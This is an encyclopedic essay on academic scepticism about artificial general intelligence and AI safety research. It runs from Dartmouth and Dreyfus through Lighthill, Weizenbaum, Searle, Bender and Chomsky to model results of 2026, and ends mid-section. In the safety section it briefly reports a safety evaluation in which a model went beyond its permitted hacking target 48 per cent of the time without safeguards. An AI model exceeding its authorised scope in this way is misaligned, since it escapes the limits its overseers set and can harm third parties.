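# Academic scepticism about artificial general intelligence and AI safety research: its history in cognitive science and how it has shifted

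## What was being doubted, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Since the 1960s philosophers, psychologists, linguists and some AI researchers have doubted that anyone will build such a system, or will build it soon, or should try. From about 2000 some academics extended their doubts to research on the dangers of such systems. Many of the doubters have worked in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience, anthropology and computer science, and others have worked in AI research. The two groups were once close to a single community but have since grown apart, so statements about what "experts" believe can depend on which group is meant.

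### A shared beginning

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten researchers spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, working on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four researchers wanted machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they hoped to learn how a network of artificial neurons might form concepts.

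The psychologist George Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, dated cognitive science's "moment of conception" to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon opened the morning by presenting their "logic machine", a program that proved theorems. Rochester, who had just been at Dartmouth, described how his group had used the largest computer then available to test a theory of how brain cells organise themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky presented his new theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thinking were parts of a larger whole.

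The idea that thinking is computation linked psychology and AI. Gentner (2019) quotes a standard statement of it from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which says that the mind contains representations and that thinking consists of "computational procedures that operate on those structures". Experimental psychologists in the United States had for decades confined themselves to observable behaviour because nobody can observe a mental event publicly. The idea freed them from this limit, since a program that solved problems by explicit internal steps showed that a theory of inner processes could be exact. For AI researchers, the same idea implied that a computer with the right program could do whatever thinking does. Critics who denied this were often also attacking the computational approach to psychology, so the quarrel over machine intelligence was from the start partly about how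 to study people.

The two fields stayed close for about twenty years. In *Psychology in Cognitive Science* (2010), the psychologist Dedre Gentner recalls that four people founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. Two were AI researchers and two were psychologists who had worked in AI. There were already signs of rivalry. When the Sloan Foundation considered funding AI in 1977, Miller argued ("shamelessly", by his own account) that the money would be spent on computers and that AI was only one of the six disciplines in the movement.

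Psychology then came to dominate cognitive science. In Gentner's sample of the journal, psychologists rose from about a quarter of the authors in 1978 to more than half in 2008. Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, examined publication data and university curricula and concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field. The AI researchers Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) replied in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science* that the field was healthier as an interdisciplinary enterprise than this suggested, but they agreed that it now studied human minds almost exclusively. They pointed out that the Cognitive Science Society's statement of its common goal did not mention computation, and that several schools within the field had defined themselves partly by opposition to it. AI meanwhile developed separately, and Langley (1997), in *Machine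 Learning for Intelligent Systems*, complained that machine learning researchers had become so occupied with simple classification tasks that they had lost touch with AI's original aim of building complete intelligent agents.

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers now differ in their training and in their everyday contact with AI systems, so surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence of what psychologists or linguists think. There are few surveys of psychologists or linguists themselves.

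### From written rules to trained networks

The early programs were mostly symbolic AI, built from explicit symbols and rules that people write. Gentner gives the example of Pat Hayes, an AI researcher who set out everyday knowledge about liquids in more than 80 statements, including that unsupported water on a flat surface will spread out. People rely on that knowledge when they rush to put a cloth in the path of a spill, though few could state it. The method makes a theory of thinking very clear, but someone has to write down everything the program needs to know, and such programs tended to break in cases their programmers had not foreseen.

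A neural network, by contrast, is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on data sets the strength of each connection, so nobody has to write the rules. The idea was already on the Dartmouth agenda under the name "neuron nets". It returned to prominence in cognitive science in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their collaborators published work on networks with several layers. In Gentner's assessment, these models showed that behaviour can look rule-governed without coming from stored rules. This point mattered a good deal in later arguments about language.

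A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, usually with further training afterwards. Many people were surprised that such narrow training produced broad abilities. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser reports one explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who says that a model has to acquire both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world to predict text well. Much of the improvement in these models has come through scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers, chiefly connection strengths, that training sets). In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues thought the major obstacle was the quality of programs and not the capacity of machines, but the record of scaling suggests that they underestimated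 how much capacity mattered.

The change of method complicates the history of scepticism, because a critic writing in 1970 was mostly thinking of symbolic programs. An argument that nobody can write down all of common sense as rules needs further work before it applies to a system that was not programmed with such rules.

### Where the term AGI came from

The goal of building AI with broad, human-level abilities is as old as the field, but the term "artificial general intelligence" is recent. In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on the subject, because their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". It later emerged that Mark Gubrud,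 a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. But he acknowledged that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The meaning of AGI has loosened since. Musser distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level, which people now tend to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who counts only breadth can say that AGI arrived several years ago, as Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig did in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, who like Goertzel belonged to the small community that first took up the term, disagrees. He expects a truly intelligent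 system to learn better than a person from far less reading, whereas today's models are trained on much of the internet.

Companies and test designers have added their own definitions. In Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, Hu Zhe sets out four incompatible ones. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic by the acceleration of research, and François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, by efficiency in learning. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as a contractual trigger. In September 2026, when journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing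 term. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so a forecast or denial of AGI means little unless its author states the definition.

### Safety, alignment and existential risk

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Failures of alignment already occur on a small scale. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a difficult or impossible hacking exercise, would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. Its successor never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the newer model.

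The larger worry is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Discussions of it usually concern superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers can work on AI safety without believing such a catastrophe is likely, and many of the failures they study don't involve superintelligence.

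### Doubts about AGI and doubts about safety research

People who describe themselves as sceptical of AGI may be making any of five claims. The strongest is that AGI is impossible because no computer, whatever its program, could match human intelligence. A weaker claim is that AGI is far off. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, as quoted on the online forum LessWrong, said it "might happen someday" but doubted it would within the next couple of centuries. A third claim, roughly Bach's position, is that current methods will not reach AGI, though someone who holds this view may be very confident that other methods will. Others think the concept is confused, since intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of. Finally, some hold that AGI should not be a goal, whether or not it is achievable.

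Different evidence bears on each of these doubts. Rapid progress counts heavily against a forecast that AGI is two centuries away, but someone who believes AGI is impossible can accept all of that progress and still hold that the last step will never come. No test score can show whether people ought to build AGI. If "AGI" has no definite meaning, then neither does "AGI is two hundred years away", so a sceptic who calls the concept confused cannot comfortably make that forecast as well.

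Doubts about AI safety research are separate from doubts about AGI itself. Some sceptics think the danger is imaginary, because even a very capable machine would have no tendency to escape control or do harm. Others think it is too remote to study, because researchers have nothing solid to work on until the systems exist. A third objection, which can hold even if the danger is real, is that worrying about it distracts from more pressing problems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called concern with AGI risk an "imprudent pastime" that draws attention from more immediate threats, and another philosopher, Alfred Nordmann, has argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Even if AGI is impossible, some safety research would still be useful, since systems well short of AGI can cause serious harm.

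The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepted one of these claims and rejected another. Writing in 2018, he did not object to the goal of general intelligence. He insisted that AI researchers had always pursued it and that almost all of them wanted to make it safe. But he also thought it was a long way off, and he dismissed one group's work on the mathematics of safe AGI as theory that nobody had put to use.

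### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Predictions about AI, from Herbert Simon's early forecasts onwards, can now be compared with existing systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from a previous bound of 240. Within days OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) treats the proof as still open to independent scrutiny but counts it as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, and notes that no test for AGI is generally accepted.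 On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9 per cent when the software around Astra preserved its reasoning between moves and 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes. The test's makers do not regard either score as proof of AGI. Results on office work were less even, with 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, though no rival in OpenAI's comparison did better on either. Reliability was a weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but on tasks of only 70 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. An AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco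 by itself lost $62,000 in the first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question.

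## Hubert Dreyfus and the first academic critics, 1965 to 1976

The first academic critics of AI were responding to dated forecasts. In a talk in November 1957, which he and Allen Newell published early the next year, Herbert Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about their characteristics. Dreyfus (1965) quoted all four predictions near the start of his attack on the field, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and hoped that AI researchers would meet on the tenth anniversary to "measure their vision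 against reality".

None of the four had come true by November 1967, though Simon was largely right about what machines would eventually do. The chess prediction took forty years instead of ten, coming true when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and the mathematical results of 2026 described above leave no doubt that computers can find important theorems. Critics disagree about when the music prediction came true, but by the 1990s David Cope's programs were writing imitations of Bach that some listeners took for the real thing. The psychology prediction did worst, because most psychological theories never became programs. Psychologists did turn from behaviourism to theories of mental processes, however, and many borrowed the language of computing, which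 Dreyfus accepted as a partial fulfilment in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Some other forecasts of the period were more cautious than is usually remembered. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced the best-known ones to their sources. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but he denied a more extravagant remark that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, which promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Of 67 British and American computer scientists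 surveyed in 1972, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years, until after 2022.

### Why Dreyfus thought rules would fail

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) writes that RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led there. Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic and held back Dreyfus's paper for a time. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer eventually decided that disliking the paper's conclusion did not justify withholding it.

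Dreyfus found that every branch of AI he examined had succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then stalled. Machine translation was the most expensive case. Five American government agencies spent about $20 million on it over ten years, and in 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee reported that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Researchers regarded such setbacks as the ordinary difficulties of a long project, but Dreyfus compared these researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

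Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem that the programs were struggling to solve. A chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud began by noticing that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the working-through "counting out" and the noticing "zeroing in". By Newell and Simon's own estimate, a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Dreyfus argued that this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He thought the player's dim awareness of the rest of the board must have guided his attention. People have the same kind of awareness of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. Programs could count out, but nobody had explained how one might zero in. Dreyfus found the same gap in a program that planned proofs in logic. The program relied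 on its programmers to divide twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it ran.

In the 1972 book Dreyfus traced the field's confidence to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that neurons work like on/off switches, so the brain processes information in discrete steps like a digital computer. He left this question to physiologists but thought their evidence already counted against the assumption, since signals between neurons came in graded strengths and the rate of firing seemed to carry information. The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules, whether or not the person is aware of them. Newell and Simon had tested this by comparing what a person said while solving a logic problem with the steps their program took, and had noted five discrepancies. Dreyfus objected that they went on to speak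 of the laws governing human behaviour without explaining these discrepancies.

The epistemological assumption is weaker. It is that rules could reproduce what people do, even if people follow no rules themselves. Dreyfus's example was riding a bicycle. A rider who stays upright winds along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The formula describes what a good rider achieves, but no rider uses it, and Dreyfus denied that such a timeless description could produce skilled behaviour from one moment to the next. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of logically independent facts, so a computer can store whatever matters as separate items. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that people find themselves in situations their needs and bodies have already organised, and pick out separate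 facts only afterwards. If he was right, a list of facts leaves out whatever makes some of them matter.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, gave an example that shows the difficulty. A boy called John has been looking for his toy box, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing implement or an enclosure for small children, and the sentence is grammatical either way. A programmer could add the usual sizes of boxes and pens, with a rule that a container must be larger than its contents, and the program would then pick the enclosure. But Dreyfus pointed out that in a conversation about promising authors people readily understand "The idea is in the pen", and an idea has no size. The programmer can write an exception for ideas, but then needs further rules for when the exception applies. Storing more facts doesn't help,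 because the program still has to find the few that are relevant to the sentence, and any rule for finding them needs another rule for when to use it. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they share the speaker's situation and purposes, so they never have to consider most irrelevant facts.

### Papert's reply and the game against Mac Hack

Many AI researchers were furious. RAND held a meeting on the paper the year after it appeared, and Dreyfus quotes a transcript in which participants called it "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". When one participant supported Dreyfus's suggestion that people and computers should work together, Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered that it was "unprincipled" to agree with Dreyfus about anything.

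In the memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) criticised Dreyfus's reasons without addressing whether his conclusions were true. Dreyfus had imagined a program that bets on horses. It would have to either check an endless list of possibly relevant facts, such as whether the horse was allergic to goldenrod or the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner, or leave some out and sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people also leave facts out and sometimes do worse than other people. He called Dreyfus's argument the "superhuman human" fallacy because it judges machines by a standard that no human meets.

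Papert also accused Dreyfus of taking his own inability to think of a method as proof that none existed. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in circles if the meaning of each word depended on its context and the context depended on the words. Papert replied that in the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 each unknown also depends on the other, yet the equations are easy to solve (x is 100 and y is 1). His example answers the charge of circularity but not the relevance problem, because whoever writes down the equations has already decided what matters.

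Papert's best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology", and had never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. The later history of scaling supports this point, though Papert did not foresee the form scaling would take. In the same memo he classed Dreyfus as an extremist, along with people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book that proved limits on what simple neural networks can do. Funding for such research then dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites.

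In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a line from his 1965 paper, that no chess program "can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the line, but he had also written in the same paper that programs were near the limit of what they could do. By 1972 he was calling himself a rank amateur and Mac Hack "at best a class C amateur". The program had lost all its tournament games for two years. One game against a weak player is little evidence about the limits of computers, but it did show that programs had improved since those he had used to argue that progress was stagnating.

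Dreyfus later recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist there, disagreed with his arguments but thought his colleagues were behaving childishly, and made a point of eating with him in public. Dreyfus left MIT for the University of California at Berkeley in 1968.

### What the later record did to Dreyfus's case

Dreyfus made claims about what computers could do, so their performance can refute those claims, unlike the later Chinese room argument, which is about whether a program understands anything. Muehlhauser had suspected that Dreyfus's opponents were right, but after reading the 1965 paper he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He allows that hindsight may have influenced him. His judgement is sound for symbolic AI. By the early to mid 1970s most researchers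 had begun to see that general intelligence would be far harder to build than they had thought. The commercial successes of the 1980s were "expert systems", which applied the rules of human specialists and worked only in narrow fields, as Dreyfus's argument about relevance would lead one to expect.

Dreyfus's claims about computers as such have held up poorly. Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" in the paper as shorthand for a computer running symbolic programs, and the text gives him some support. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including the brain. But he thought such a simulation would take a prohibitive amount of time, and he wrote that significant progress in areas including everyday language and chess "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Progress in both came on digital computers. Deep Blue won largely by counting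 out moves, examining about 200 million positions a second. Bar-Hillel had claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen", but current language models do it routinely, though nobody gave them a rule about the sizes of boxes.

Dreyfus objected to the psychological and epistemological assumptions of symbolic AI, and his objections do not transfer easily to neural networks. In 1972 he remarked that a computer could simulate a large array of randomly connected neurons and that such a program would be "in no sense a heuristic program", which put it outside his criticism. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the two abilities he had distinguished in chess players. Its trained networks picked out promising moves, and a search then counted out their consequences.

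In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus treated neural-network research as a rival school of AI, which took learning rather than problem solving as its model of intelligence and used statistics rather than logic. They were more hopeful about this school than the symbolic one, but warned that a network might generalise from its examples in ways that no person would. They suspected that it would share the human sense of what resembles what only if it had something like human needs and a human body. This is the part of Dreyfus's case that still applies to current systems. Language models have no bodies and yet generalise well enough to converse and translate, so the strong form of the claim looks wrong. A weaker form is harder to dismiss after lapses of everyday judgement like those of the AI shopkeeper in San Francisco.

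### The Lighthill report

In Britain the criticism came from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked him to review the field. His *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning programs for practical jobs such as recognising printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, in which psychologists and biologists tested models of the brain and behaviour. Category B was the building of robots and other general-purpose programs, which Lighthill also called a bridge because it was supposed to connect the other two. He thought automation and brain modelling were worthwhile, despite disappointments, because each served an established field, but he found the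 work on robots much less convincing. John McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out what AI researchers believed they were doing, which was studying problem solving in its own right, whether by people, animals or machines.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". When a program searches for a solution by considering sequences of steps, the number of sequences multiplies with every step. Papert gives 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion. Realistic problems can be harder still, because they may lack chess's fixed rules and small board. Lighthill concluded that methods which worked on small artificial problems would fail on realistic ones unless people supplied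 detailed knowledge of each subject, and a program that depends on such knowledge is no longer general.

Dreyfus had made much the same point about exponential growth in 1965, and both men were right about exhaustive search, because faster computers can search only a few steps further. But Lighthill gave too little weight to the possibility that a program might learn which branches to ignore. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, a modest precedent, had already used learning to improve its play and had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

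Lighthill's report probably triggered the British cuts in AI funding and had a minor influence elsewhere. Histories of AI often blame it for the collapse of British research. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, states that it "formed the basis" for the government's decision to end support for AI in all but two universities. The timing fits, but the report may have served partly to justify doubts that officials already had. The historian Jon Agar found that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. In the United States, money for machine translation had already dried up after the committee's findings of 1966, and the Mansfield Amendment, an act of Congress, pushed the Defense Department's research agency towards projects with a military purpose. Funding did not fall everywhere. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered the decade from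 about 1975 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall support up, and in the 1980s the British government restored the money it had withdrawn.

### Weizenbaum's moral objection

Weizenbaum, who had kept Dreyfus company at lunch, came to think that the argument over what computers could do missed something more important. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It did not understand what they typed, yet people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He was shocked that some psychiatrists saw in it the beginnings of automated therapy.

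In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) Weizenbaum declined to set an upper limit on machine intelligence. He argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. In his view, a judge or a therapist has to understand other people as someone who has lived a human life, and a machine's intelligence, however great, would remain alien to human concerns. He concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". McCarthy had once asked him in a debate what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and had answered "nothing", but Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

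McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He complained that Weizenbaum never named a specific task that computers could not do, and warned that vehement but vague moralising invites abuse by people in authority. McCarthy thought using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was up to it. He judged the machine by its results, whereas Weizenbaum thought a patient or a defendant is owed another human being's attention, however good the machine's results.

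Weizenbaum also opposed research on speech recognition, partly because he expected the machines to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford them, which would make them useful mainly for surveillance. He was wrong about the expense, and ordinary phones can now recognise speech. His observation about ELIZA has held up much better, since many people now turn to chatbots for company and advice while knowing that they are talking to a program. Researchers can now test McCarthy's question about therapy by measuring whether patients improve. A good result would satisfy McCarthy but would not answer Weizenbaum's objection. People who oppose building AGI on moral grounds today make the same kind of objection.

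## Whether a program can understand: from the Chinese room to language models

Dreyfus argued that programs would fail at things people find easy. John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley, argued that even a program that succeeded completely would understand nothing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers know, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored a general description of what happens in restaurants.

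Searle did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for testing theories of the mind. He rejected "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands a story and that the program explains how people understand it.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese symbols, then a second batch with rules, in English, for matching the second to the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To people outside, both sets of answers look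 equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

In the Chinese case, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese. He doesn't, so running the program is not enough. A better program would make no difference, because a person could also follow its rules without understanding Chinese. As Searle put it, a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

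Searle had tried the example on AI researchers, and some at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle found it hard to take seriously the suggestion that the man would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He argued that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also thought that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would count as understanding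 too.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy argued that the Chinese process the man carries out in his head could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll, after the two personalities who share a body in Stevenson's story, and held that Jekyll knows Chinese provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. This challenges the weakest step in Searle's argument, the inference that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't. People recognise faces without any access to the process that does it. But McCarthy's point shows only that Jekyll might understand Chinese.

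Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle thought they had thereby conceded that manipulating symbols was not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms. He doesn't know this and still understands nothing. The exchange is topical again because developers now train language models on images and sound as well as text. On Searle's view, a picture reaches the model as more uninterpreted symbols.

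Searle gave a similar answer to the proposal that a program could understand Chinese by simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man could open and close valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those cells, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If the argument works, it applies to neural networks as well as to Schank's programs. That is why it remained relevant after symbolic AI declined, while much of Dreyfus's case did not.

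Searle argued that a program could not be sufficient for thinking by itself. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain might think too, even if it were made of different materials. The Chinese room sets no limit on what programs can do, because it assumes that the answers are perfect. It is therefore not an argument against AGI defined by performance, and no test result can refute it. A system could match people at every cognitive task, and be very useful or very dangerous, without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

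### The octopus and the parrot

Forty years later, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument that did lead to predictions. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they defined meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The language models of the time learned only from text, which Bender and Koller called form. They argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

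In Bender and Koller's example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk, but when A describes a new coconut catapult and asks about B's experience of building one, the octopus can offer only vague praise, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Later, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to use them for defence. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no help, and that A would discover the deception if A survived long enough. They gave A's plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

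The man in Searle's room would have told A what to do about the bear, but Bender and Koller's octopus could not, so their claim can be checked against what language models do. Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the claim. Two differences between the models and the octopus limit this evidence. The models have read a great deal about bears, which the octopus had not, and most of them no longer learn from text alone, which was the case Bender and Koller's thesis concerned. Developers also train them on images and on people's judgements of their answers. Even so, Bender and Koller expected the lack of meaning to show up in ordinary requests for help, and it rarely does.

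Bender returned to the point in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and two other researchers. Most of the paper concerned the social harms of large models, but critics still use the phrase "stochastic parrot" from its title. It describes a system that puts together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". On this account, readers supply the meaning because they can't help looking for an intention behind fluent sentences.

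Critics use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for two different claims. One is Searle's claim that the model understands nothing. The other, which experiments can test, is that the model can only recombine its training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports trials in which models translated into made-up languages, and offers them as evidence that models form abstractions by way of meaning, though the translations varied considerably between attempts. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor pointed out that the contrast between filling gaps in the training data and going beyond it is hard to define, because the space of possible texts is so large that almost any new input lies outside the training data.

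Some philosophers also argue that the meaning of a chatbot's output is not all in the reader's mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) considers a user named Guinzburg, whose writing ChatGPT described falsely. To call those descriptions false, a critic has to treat them as claims about her writing, and so as meaningful. That seems right about the sentences, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT understood them, since a sentence in a phrase book also has a meaning.

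### Chomsky's essay and the tests that followed

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the *New York Times* published the best-known attack on language models by linguists, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull 2023). It granted that such programs could help with computer programming or suggest rhymes for light verse, but said that they had "ineradicable defects" and that a machine with real understanding could not arrive while machine learning of this kind dominated AI. Chomsky and his colleagues argued that a child can work out the grammar of a language from very little data because an inborn "operating system" restricts the languages it can learn. A machine learning program has no such restriction, they said, so it learns languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as human ones. They also objected that these programs predict without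 explaining. A program might predict that a dropped apple will fall, but an explanation would include the claim that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, and they considered thought of this kind the mark of intelligence.

Their linguistic example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means there is no reasoning with John. They said a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means he ate something. By analogy, a program might shorten "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" to "John is too stubborn to talk to" and conclude that John will not talk to someone.

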